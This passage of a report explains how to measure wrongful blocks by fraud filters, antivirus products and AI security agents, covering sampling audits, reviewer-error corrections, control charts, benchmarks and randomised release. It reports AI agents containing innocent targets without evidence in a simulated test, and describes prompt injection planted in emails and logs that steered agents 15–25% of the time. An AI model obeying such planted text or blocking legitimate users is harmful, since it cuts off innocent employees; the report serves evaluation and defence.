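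This plan measures only errors among blocks. To estimate recall, the auditor must also look for harmful cases the system allowed, which are much harder to find. In the login example, the filter misses 1,000 hostile logins among the nearly 100 million it allows, so a random sample of 1,000 allowed logins would have about a 1% chance of containing any. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes how sorting content by a classifier's score before sampling reduces the labelling needed to estimate recall.

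### Sampling by severity

Even within one type, some errors matter far more than others. On May 26, 2026, GitHub's automated account review wrongly suspended the account that GitHub Actions, the site's service for running automated jobs, used to identify itself. According to GitHub's *Incident with Actions and Pages* (2026), no newly queued jobs started for more than an hour and a half. GitHub restored the account and then exempted it from further automated review. A random sample of 1,000 from a million blocks would have a 0.1% chance of including that one block.

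An auditor can give such cases a better chance of selection. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 closed accounts in the audit plan run services or receive income on which other people rely. The auditor reviews all 50 and a random 350 of the other 950. Each of the 50 has a weight of 1, and each of the 350 has a weight of 950/350, or about 2.7. If 10 of the 50 closures and 70 of the 350 were wrong, the estimate is 10 + 70 × 950/350 = 200 wrongful closures, as before. The auditor still makes 400 reviews, but now knows about every wrongful closure among the 50 accounts on which other people rely.

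More generally, if block $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$ of selection, the auditor counts it $1/\pi_i$ times. The estimate of total errors is

$$\hat{E} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a wrongful block and 0 for a correct one. To estimate harm instead of errors, the auditor multiplies each $y_i$ by a measure of harm, such as the hours the person lost. The two adjustments are easy to confuse. Dividing by $\pi_i$ corrects for how the auditor chose the cases, while multiplying by hours is a judgement about what counts. Severe cases that get extra reviews and no correction will make the system look worse than it is. A case with no chance of selection is worse still, because no weight can bring it back.

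Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company gives each item a sampling weight

$$w = C^{\nu}(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C$ is the number of views, $s$ a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that keeps low-risk items in the draw. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and risk affect selection. A language model then labels the sampled items. In three policy areas, using the risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking items for the same number of labels.

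The score affects only which items Pinterest examines, not whether they are found to break the rules. Because Pinterest divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, a less accurate score widens the margin of error but does not introduce systematic error. Pinterest is looking for harmful content that people saw, which is the opposite mistake from a wrongful block, but an auditor could use the same design with severity in place of views.

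Very unequal weights reduce accuracy. To monitor this, Dobi and colleagues calculate an effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted reviews that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

In this formula, $w_i$ is the weight of reviewed case $i$ in the final estimate. The plan with 400 blocks of each type gives a result of about 440, so its 1,200 reviews estimate the total about as precisely as 440 equally weighted reviews would. They are far more useful for estimates about the closures.

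### Mistakes by reviewers

So far the reviewers have always been right. Real reviewers make mistakes, for reasons that experiments on them explore, and these mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose 2% of blocks are truly wrong. Reviewers recognise 80% of the wrongful blocks and also find fault with 5% of the correct ones. They will report an error rate of

0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 1.6% + 4.9% = 6.5%

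In a million blocks, reviewers would therefore report 65,000 errors when the true number is 20,000. Three quarters of the blocks they call wrong were correct. The auditor faces the same base-rate problem that Axelsson described.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If $s$ is the share of wrongful blocks that reviewers recognise and $e$ the share of correct blocks that they wrongly fault, the reported rate is $s\theta + e(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the same relation for $\theta$:

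$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - e}{s - e} = \frac{0.065 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true rate at which the two kinds of mistake balance, which is 20% for these reviewers. They report too many errors when the true rate is below 20% and too few when it is above. In the audit plan, they would report 5.75% for sign-up refusals instead of 1%, 12.5% for declines instead of 10%, and the correct 20% for closures. The reported total would be about 61,000 wrongful blocks instead of 14,600. An auditor comparing the three types would also think declines were about twice as error-prone as sign-up refusals, when they are actually ten times as error-prone.

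The correction needs accurate values of $s$ and $e$. Suppose reviewers actually fault 6% of correct blocks, not 5%. The same reported rate of 6.5% then implies a true rate of only 0.7%. If they fault 4%, it implies 3.3%. To measure these values, the auditor needs a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers that the reviewers judge without seeing the answers. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this set in the margin:

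$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{e(1-e)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-e)^2}$$

where $p$ is the reported rate, $n$ the number of reviews, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the numbers of correct and wrongful blocks in the calibration set. With 200 of each, the margin on the 2% estimate is at least ±4 points, however many blocks the reviewers check. When errors are rare, the second term dominates, so the auditor should add mostly correct blocks. With 2,000 correct and 200 wrongful blocks, the minimum margin falls to about ±1.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for instance ten cases of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

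The correction is useless if reviewers are barely better than chance, because the denominator $s-e$ is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable in this case. If reviewers recognise 30% of wrongful blocks and fault 20% of correct ones, a change of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

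*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI reviewer checked conversations where AI agents handled transactions. In one batch the reviewer reported no faults, although people confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so it cannot recover the missed faults. In other batches the reviewer did report faults, and the corrected estimate was three to six times higher, but this was only rough because nobody had measured how often the reviewer faulted good work.

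An AI system that audits another's blocks can check far more cases than people can, but the extra cases reduce only the first term of the variance. If the auditor relies on the same incomplete records as the blocking agent, it may approve exactly the blocks that the agent got wrong. The calibration set must contain enough of these cases to reveal the problem. In a simpler approach, Pinterest usually leaves its main figure uncorrected and monitors the labelling model's error rates over time, with people checking a random part of each day's items. A second human opinion can also help, and Meta's *Precision* mentions a third person who settles disagreements between two labellers.

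Even a perfect correction corrects only the total number of errors. It can show that about 20,000 of 65,000 suspected errors are real, but it can't identify which 20,000 people should get their accounts back.

### Sudden faults

A daily sample can reveal a fault only after that day's wrongful blocks have happened. At a million blocks a day, the platform makes about 41,700 an hour. If a fault makes half of them wrong for one hour, the platform wrongly blocks about 20,800 people, more than on an entire normal day. The next morning, the auditor's random sample of 1,000 contains about 35 errors instead of the normal 15, which shows the auditor that something went wrong.

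A control chart helps the auditor decide when a change is too large to be chance. The simplest kind for error rates, the p chart, plots each day's rate against the long-run average, with limits usually three standard errors above and below it, as in *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*. For daily samples of 1,000 with an average error rate of 1.46%, the limits are about 0.3% and 2.6%. A day with 26 or more errors exceeds the upper limit, which would happen by chance once or twice a year. The 35 errors after the faulty hour are well above that limit.

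Such a chart is slow to detect drift. If the error rate rises to 1.9%, the platform makes about 4,400 more wrongful blocks every day, but the daily sample reaches 26 errors only about one day in fourteen. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* describes two alternatives that also use earlier results. A CUSUM chart adds up the excess over a reference value:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

With $k = 17$, daily counts of 20, 21, 19, 22 and 20 errors bring the sum to 17. An alarm set at 15 goes off on the fifth day, though no single day came near 26 errors. An EWMA chart instead plots a moving average that gives older days less weight. ASTM, a standards organisation, recommends these charts for shifts smaller than 1.5 standard deviations, and warns that adding more alarm rules to an ordinary chart also adds false alarms.

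Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in what people posted moved the daily figures more than sampling error did. Limits based only on sampling error would then be too narrow, so an auditor should set them from past variation as well. A day with few attacks can also lower precision without any fault in the filter, as in the login example.

Pinterest averages its figures over seven days and alerts a staff member when they change enough from one week to the next. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5%. By the same formula, the simple sample of 1,000 blocks a day could reliably detect only a relative change of about 39% or more, which is 5,700 extra wrongful blocks a day.

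An alarm on the number of blocks is much faster because it needs no reviews. A computer can compare the number of blocks in the last minute with the same minute in previous weeks, separately for each rule, region and type of customer. If a fault adds so many wrongful blocks that half of all blocks are wrong, the total nearly doubles, and the alarm can sound within minutes. But the alarm will miss a fault that replaces correct blocks with wrongful ones and leaves the total unchanged. It will also miss a small, steady error like the one from GitHub's outdated rules, because the error becomes part of the normal level.

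A jump in volume can also mean that the system is correctly stopping an attack. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, described this confusion after an outage on November 18, 2025. A database change had produced a faulty file for its bot detector, a model that scores requests to help identify those sent by machines. On the newer part of the network, websites returned error pages. On the older part, every request got a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked large numbers of people by mistake.

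The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Staff at first suspected an attack. The system regenerated the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, coincidentally went down too. Engineers installed a good file only at 14:30.

A small, immediate sample could help distinguish an attack from a fault. Suppose staff check ten random blocks from the last few minutes. At the normal error rate of 1.46%, the chance that three or more are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If half of all blocks are wrong, the chance is about 95%. One reviewer could check ten blocks in 20 minutes, and five reviewers could do it in four minutes. A daily audit comes too late for sudden faults, even if its sample is large enough. The quick check works only if reviewers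 can recognise a wrongful block on the spot, which may be harder for a declined payment than for an employee's isolated laptop.

Staged release limits the damage a faulty rule or model can do before anyone responds. A new rule or model first applies to a small share of traffic, and software compares the results with those from the rest before extending it. In the example, a faulty rule that reached 1% of traffic for its first hour would cause about 208 wrongful blocks instead of 20,800. Cloudflare already released software this way, starting with its own employees and then free customers. But it sent changes in settings, including updates to the bot detector, to the whole network within seconds. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promised to release these in stages too and to reverse them automatically if measurements worsened.

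In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that the work was complete. The bot detector would now reject an unreadable file and keep using the last good one, or let traffic through if it had none. The company expects the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

The method suits AI security agents because a new model version or a changed instruction can alter many decisions at once. But the first users may not be typical, so a rule that wrongly blocks people who use screen readers could pass a trial among employees. Staging also delays protection for everyone else. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a widely used web framework, when it caused a second outage that affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. A slower release might have prevented the outage,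 but it would have left some customers exposed to the flaw for longer.

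## Controlled tests of blocking systems

Reviewers in a sample audit need a way to tell a correct block from a wrongful one. A declined payment has no outcome to check, so they have only the data that made it look suspicious. The same is true of a refused login.

### Missing outcomes

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome of a case, and the labels are selective because an earlier decision determines which cases get one. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), they showed that outcomes produced by past human decisions can severely limit what anyone can learn about different decisions. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem, called verification bias. If only the patients who look ill get the definitive test, estimates of how well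 doctors diagnose the disease can be wrong.

Bail is a common example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge kept in jail, nobody can check whether the algorithm was right.

An auditor might estimate the unknown outcomes of blocked cases from similar cases that were allowed. If many payments just below the cut-off turned out to be fraudulent, the blocked payments just above it probably would have too. The estimate gets less reliable further from the cut-off, and some blocked cases have no similar allowed cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases people find very easy to reject never appear in the labelled data.

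The records may also omit something the decision-maker knew. Suppose an analyst leaves a suspicious laptop connected after phoning its owner, but doesn't log the call. In the records, that laptop looks just like the ones the analyst isolated, but it was much safer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

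Missing outcomes also make later models worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud filter, Manapat described training and deploying a model, then repeating the process a year later. The second model was clearly worse. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat attributed the decline mainly to the first model, which had blocked suspicious payments and so kept their outcomes out of the second model's training data.

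A decision to isolate a computer is easier to check than a decision to decline a payment, because an investigator can examine the computer's files and ask its owner what happened. The evidence may still be ambiguous if the attacker used only a stolen password and ordinary tools, or if the block came before the attacker had done anything. In a controlled test, the tester makes sure they can find out whether a block would be correct, either by constructing the case or by letting a suspicious one continue.

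### Simulated incidents

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests how often AI agents contain the wrong thing during an attack. Each episode simulates one intrusion into a company, starting with a phishing email. The attacker then uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker within fixed rules and carries on unless the defending agent stops it.

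The defending agent has 15 steps, in which it can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a web domain, reset a user's account and submit a report. The software scores the agent's actual containment actions against the facts of the scenario and ignores the report's description of them. Four models each played 40 episodes.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes in which it acted | Average step of first containment |
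|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 (100%) | 33 (82.5%) | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 (92.5%) | 26 (65%) | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 (75%) | 23 (57.5%) | 77% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 25 (62.5%) | 18 (45%) | 72% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also blocked unrelated things. In most containments, the agent acted without first fetching trusted evidence about the target. The share with such evidence ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 54% for DeepSeek 3.2.

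Barnes concludes that Sonnet 4.5 shows some restraint and GPT-5.2 shows none. The fourth column, calculated from Barnes's figures, weakens that conclusion. When a model acted, it made a wrong containment in 70% to 82.5% of episodes, and with so few episodes the differences between models could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 made fewer wrong containments largely because it more often did nothing. Every episode included a real attack, so Sonnet 4.5 left the attack entirely uncontained in 15 of 40 episodes.

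The scoring did not penalise agents for letting the attacker continue. A correct containment earned a point, and a wrong one lost half a point, up to a cap. Barnes designed the scoring this way so that agents would first learn to choose the right action, and warns against using the total score to decide whether an agent is ready for use. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest total despite wrong containments in 65% of its episodes, and Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest.

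Barnes calls the share of episodes with a wrong containment the "false positive rate". The term usually means the share of legitimate computers, accounts and domains that an agent wrongly blocks. If each episode had 50 legitimate targets and the agent wrongly blocked one of them in 82.5% of episodes, the usual rate would be below 2%. Precision is also less alarming, since the models made 0.42 to 0.44 wrong containments for each correct one, which means roughly 70% of their containments were right. An agent can therefore have 70% precision and an 82.5% "false positive rate", though its wrong containments still harm the employees they cut off.

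Barnes also planted instructions in the emails and logs to steer the agents, a technique called prompt injection. Crude commands rarely worked, but instructions written to fit the business context succeeded 15% to 25% of the time. An attempt counted as a success if the agent took an action using a detail, such as the name of a computer, that appeared only in the planted text. An attacker could use this technique to make a company's agent block an innocent employee.

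The test has no human baseline, so it can't show whether an analyst given 15 steps would have done better. GPT-5.2 had 33 bad episodes out of 40, and the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 68% to 91%. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of standard-difficulty evaluation scenarios, 20 in one place and 40 in another.

All four models are now out of date, and later tests in 2026 measured different things. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases derived from 129 real incident patterns, replayed in a controlled cloud environment. Unlike OpenSec, it included false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms, taking the rest for attacks.

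If 50 of 1,000 alerts were real, then at the rates Begimher and colleagues measured, the agent would confirm about 49 of them and 253 of the 950 false alarms. If it blocked on every confirmation, about 84% of its blocks would be wrong. But the test, which was the vendor's own, measured verdicts rather than blocks, and a company could require more evidence before blocking.

*SecRespond* (2026) gave agents a copy of a compromised computer's disk, along with alerts and scans from a security product. The agents could find the problems that the alerts exposed, but they struggled to search the disk for others and to finish the repair. Every computer in the test had been attacked, so the test measures incomplete responses but not wrongful blocks.

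### Replays of recorded cases

Recordings of real networks capture some of the unusual but ordinary employee behavior that a simulation's designer might not think to include. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) used 58 days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. The records mark the actions of a red team, people hired to behave like attackers, who broke into some of the machines during that period. On the last eight days, which were excluded from its training data, the system's precision was 91% and its recall was 87%.

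These figures are far better than OpenSec's, but the two tests are hardly comparable. SENTINEL-RL's decisions come from a small model trained on this network's login patterns, while a language model writes the explanations. The system also only had to reach verdicts on recorded activity, which its decisions could not change. If it had isolated a computer on the first day, the recording would still have shown the attacker using it on the second. The Los Alamos records date from 2015 or earlier.

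Payment companies can replay old transactions in the same way. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a language-model agent on 16,140 payments from nine weeks. It replayed the final period in its original order and hid the outcomes from the agent. One week had 235 fraudulent payments and no other week had more than 103, so the test also showed how the agent performed when fraud rose suddenly.

About 5% of these payments were fraudulent, because the sample contained all the known fraud but only some of the legitimate payments. Sampling this way saves effort but inflates precision. On 10,000 such payments, a model with 80% precision and 80% recall catches 400 of 500 frauds and wrongly blocks 100 of 9,500 legitimate payments. Stripe's *How we built it* gives a fraud rate of about one in 1,000 payments. At that rate, the same model would catch 800 frauds in a million live payments but block about 10,500 legitimate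 ones, so its precision would be 7%. A tester can correct for this by weighting the legitimate payments, as in a stratified sample.

Weighting cannot add back the payments that an earlier filter declined, so some developers assign those payments a probable outcome, a technique called reject inference. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports precision by value, the share of blocked money that was fraudulent. With the threshold set to catch 80% of fraud, a company's existing model reached 47% and an agent that learned only from known outcomes reached about 50%. An agent that also allowed for declined payments reached 55%, which means that 45% of the money it blocked was legitimate.

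### Known clean files and websites

Independent antivirus laboratories count wrongful blocks by testing products on files they know are harmless. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, scans and runs these files in the same way as malware. It counts several alarms in one application as a single alarm and excludes questionable programs, such as tools for cracking software licences.

AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products in March 2026. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) reports between 2 and 54 false alarms per product, averaging 14. More than ten false alarms can lower a product's award. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection, each missing 2 of 10,000 malicious files, but lost the top award because each had 19 false alarms.

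| Product | Malicious files missed, of 10,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 2 | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 3 |
| Panda | 83 | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 8 |

The trade-off between the two kinds of error within a single product did not hold across products. Kaspersky made few errors of either kind, and Panda made many of both.

The laboratory does not give the number of clean files, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from these counts. Fourteen false alarms would be a poor result for 1,000 files but a good result for a million. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) acknowledges that no collection could include every legitimate file, and argues that the comparison between products is what matters. It also reports that some vendors dispute the results, objecting that a program is too new, has too few users, or must be malware because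 other products flag it. The laboratory usually rejects these arguments.

Fifteen of the 20 products flagged the same clean package, listed as Thinkgrinder, but their verdicts were not all independent. Several share a detection engine, so the 15 products represent at most eight separate engines, and AV-Comparatives says vendors increasingly copy one another's verdicts.

In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026*, none of the 16 business products raised a false alarm on common business software. On uncommon and non-business files, the results ranged from at most 5 false alarms for products such as Microsoft's to between 31 and 65 for Elastic's. Elastic's product had stopped every threat in both protection tests. In a separate test with live web threats, the products raised between 0 and 16 false alarms each. AV-Comparatives advises organisations that write their own software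 to look at the results for uncommon files.

Those results depend on settings that the vendors chose, so a customer with different settings will get different results. CrowdStrike, for example, set its protection to "Extra Aggressive". A vendor must keep the same settings for every test, which prevents it from using strict ones to catch malware and lenient ones to avoid false alarms.

Tests on a fixed date are also likely to miss the errors that affect the most people. Vendors usually put widely used files on an approved list or correct errors involving them very quickly. The sudden mass errors described earlier, such as Defender's quarantine of Datto RMM, can begin and end between two tests.

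A clean file is harmless no matter who opens it, but an AI agent often has to judge behaviour, and a technician and a thief can use the same remote-access program. An equivalent test for agents would need a collection of harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator running an unusual script at night, or an employee signing in from abroad and opening a database for the first time. A company can stage such activity on its own network and count how often the agent blocks it. The false alarms in SIR-Bench come closest to this among the published tests of agents.

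### Randomised release

Staged cases show how a system handles situations the tester thought of. An operator can learn about the people its system actually blocks by letting a small random share of them through. Manapat's talk is an early public account of how a payment company does this.

In Manapat's example, the filter scores a million payments, and 100,000 score above 50, the threshold for blocking. The filter blocks 95% of those and releases the other 5%, chosen at random, to see which ones cardholders dispute. Each released payment represents 20 of the 100,000.

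| | Legitimate | Fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50, all allowed | 890,000 | 10,000 | 900,000 |
| Above 50, released | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Above 50, estimated total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 80%, because 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments were fraudulent. The filter would catch 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. It would also block 20,000 of 910,000 legitimate payments, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Without releasing those 5,000 payments, the company would know only the figures in the first row.

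The test lets through 4,000 frauds that the filter would have stopped. If each costs \$50, an invented figure, the test costs \$200,000, less whatever the sellers earn from the 1,000 honest buyers who got through. Releasing 1% would cut the cost to \$40,000 but widen the margin of error on precision from 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets \$10,000 a month for such fraud. At \$50 per fraud, that covers about 250 releases, which gives a margin of 5 points.

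A company can spend this money better by releasing fewer of the payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. It might release one payment in three near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain, and only one in 10,000 at a score of 100. The company then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) similarly suggests concentrating on payments that would cost little if fraudulent, or for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

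The same records can test a cut-off that nobody has used. Manapat's illustration has four payments with known outcomes:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraudulent |

With a cut-off of 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. Raising the cut-off to 62 removes the legitimate payment from the blocked group and brings precision to 100%, while recall stays at 5/6, or 83%. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but a company with millions of records can compare many models and cut-offs this way.

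Stripe's estimates of precision and recall over a moving 90-day period were unstable because some payments had very large weights. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts 10,000 times, so the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period. Repeated attempts also cause difficulty because they are not independent. For example, a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole session together.

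The results also arrive slowly, because a cardholder may take two months to notice a fraudulent charge. Randomised release therefore works for measuring a filter regularly, but it would be useless for detecting a fault that began an hour ago.

### When release is too dangerous

A fraudulent payment rarely costs much more than the amount charged, but an intruder whom a company deliberately leaves on its network could encrypt every machine or steal the records of customers who never agreed to the experiment. The company would also learn almost nothing about its error rate if it isolated 20 computers a year and released 5% of them, because it would release only one. It might not even recognize a mistake if the intruder was quiet, since there is no cardholder to complain.

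Even payment companies may find it too expensive to release blocked transactions. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) describes a statistical method from Meta that estimates how many blocked transactions were fraudulent without releasing any. It matches blocked transactions with allowed ones that have similar predicted outcomes. Tocker reports acceptable errors in several uses and suggests that the method could work for malware. The method should be least reliable where the system blocks every case of a certain kind, because there are no similar allowed cases to match.

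Shadow running is usually a better choice for an AI security agent. The agent receives live cases and records what it would do but cannot act, while the existing system and its analysts continue to make the decisions. SENTINEL-RL's design lets a new model run beside the active one in this way.

Suppose an agent in shadow mode reviews 3,000 alerts in a month and would have isolated a computer in 60 cases. Analysts investigate all 60 and find 12 harmless. The estimated share of wrongful blocks is 20% (95% interval: 12% to 32%), and nobody has lost a connection because of the agent. The analysts should reach their verdicts without seeing the agent's, or they may simply agree with it.

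Shadow running doesn't remove the selective labels problem. If the existing system isolates a computer first, the agent's decision about it has no observable outcome either. The company also can't see what the agent's blocks would have changed. For example, isolating a computer at 9:00 might have stopped an attack that triggered five more alerts by noon, and the agent in shadow mode will judge those alerts too.

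A step-up check requires more proof instead of refusing outright. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes deciding, for each payment, whether to request extra authentication through 3D Secure, in which the cardholder's bank may ask for confirmation. A company can do the same with a suspicious login. Each pass probably identifies a legitimate user whom an outright block would have harmed.

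Failed identity checks are harder to interpret than passed ones. If 300 of 1,000 suspicious users pass, the other 700 include thieves, people who gave up and people who didn't have their phone with them. The 300 are a rough lower limit on the number of legitimate users only if few thieves can pass. An identity check also does little against malware already running on the user's own computer.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues add a step that simulates each containment on a simplified copy of the network before it takes effect. The simulation checks for wider damage, such as the loss of the only server that translates web addresses. This can prevent a correct diagnosis from leading to a disastrous block, but it does not test whether the suspicion was right. Their system also requires human approval before it disconnects a computer.

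### Evidence about a live agent

The tests differ in how they obtain the correct answer and in how closely their cases resemble an agent's real work.

| Test | Source of the correct answer | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated incident | The designer's script | Wrong actions during an attack, and their side effects | How often such cases occur on a real network |
| Replay | Outcomes already on record | Verdicts on real past activity | Effects of the agent's own actions |
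| Clean files or staged harmless activity | The tester's knowledge | Wrongful blocks on the chosen cases | Legitimate behaviour that nobody chose |
| Randomised release | What released cases turn out to be | Precision, recall and false positive rate in live use | Cases too dangerous to release |
| Shadow running | Later investigation by analysts | Likely wrongful blocks on current cases | What the blocks would have changed |
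| Step-up check | The user's response | Some of the legitimate users under suspicion | Why the others failed |

Only randomised release measures all three rates directly in live use, but it is also the hardest method for a security team to accept. None of the published tests of security agents described here measured wrongful blocks by an agent acting alone on a working network. OpenSec shows that capable models blocked far too readily in a simulation, but a commercial agent with tighter limits might not. The 91% precision in SENTINEL-RL's replay does not show that such an agent would be safe.

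For a company with few isolations, the most practical approach is probably to combine staged harmless activity with a long period of shadow running, then investigate every real isolation thoroughly once the agent can act. Investigation is a much better check here than it would be for payments, because investigators can still examine the isolated computer.

The results apply only to the version tested, so the company should keep its staged tasks and recorded cases and repeat them before each update. Vallabhaneni and colleagues already require every new version of their system to keep its recall above a minimum on recorded attacks. Capping the number of wrongful blocks on harmless activity would similarly protect legitimate users.

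## Experiments on the people and models that review blocks

Sample audits and shadow running both depend on a reviewer who can tell wrongful blocks from correct ones. The reviewer can usually see the machine's decision, and people tend to accept such decisions without checking them enough, a habit called automation bias. A reviewer with this bias will approve wrongful blocks.

### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict

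The experiment closest to this situation appears in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono gave 167 professional security analysts 25 emails each, all of which Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group worked without AI. Another saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's own triage agent, and was told that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The agent had judged every email correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict.

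| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong answers, analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The second row shows the equivalent of wrongful blocks, harmless emails that the agent called malicious. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the mistake 54% of the time, but analysts without AI misjudged the same emails almost as often. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The experiment is too small to settle that, because with one such email per analyst, the true effect of seeing the verdict could be anything from 13 percentage points fewer misses to 25 points more. The scoring also favored answering "malicious". Analysts got four points for catching a malicious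 email and one for clearing a harmless one, so "malicious" had the higher expected score whenever the chance that an email was malicious was above 20%.

Automation bias is much clearer in the last row. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of the attacks, compared with 17% without AI. This matters for the 57% of teams in Kohgadai's survey that have a person review every AI verdict before closing an alert.

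How an AI system presents its advice can change the result. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law that each post broke. A third had no AI help. For another third, the AI highlighted one legal provision and gave a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Everyone with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

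When the advice was wrong, 74% of participants who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion, even though the arguments also leaned towards the wrong answer. When the advice was correct, the two groups did about equally well (82% and 87%), and the group that saw arguments took about half a minute longer. Weighing arguments did not make people more lenient. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of the group that saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of the single-suggestion group, a difference that could be chance. The participants were ordinary users, and professional moderators might respond differently.

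Expertise and a stake in the outcome may reduce automation bias. Nine of the experiments in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others paid online workers to do tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had an incentive to hurry.

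### When errors are rare

Reviewers also miss mistakes because mistakes are rare, a problem that isn't specific to AI. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, which is now called the low-prevalence effect. The miss rate rose from 7% when half of the images contained a target to 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Training does not remove the effect. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested expert mammographers during their clinical work. The mammographers missed 30% of cancers in that setting and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

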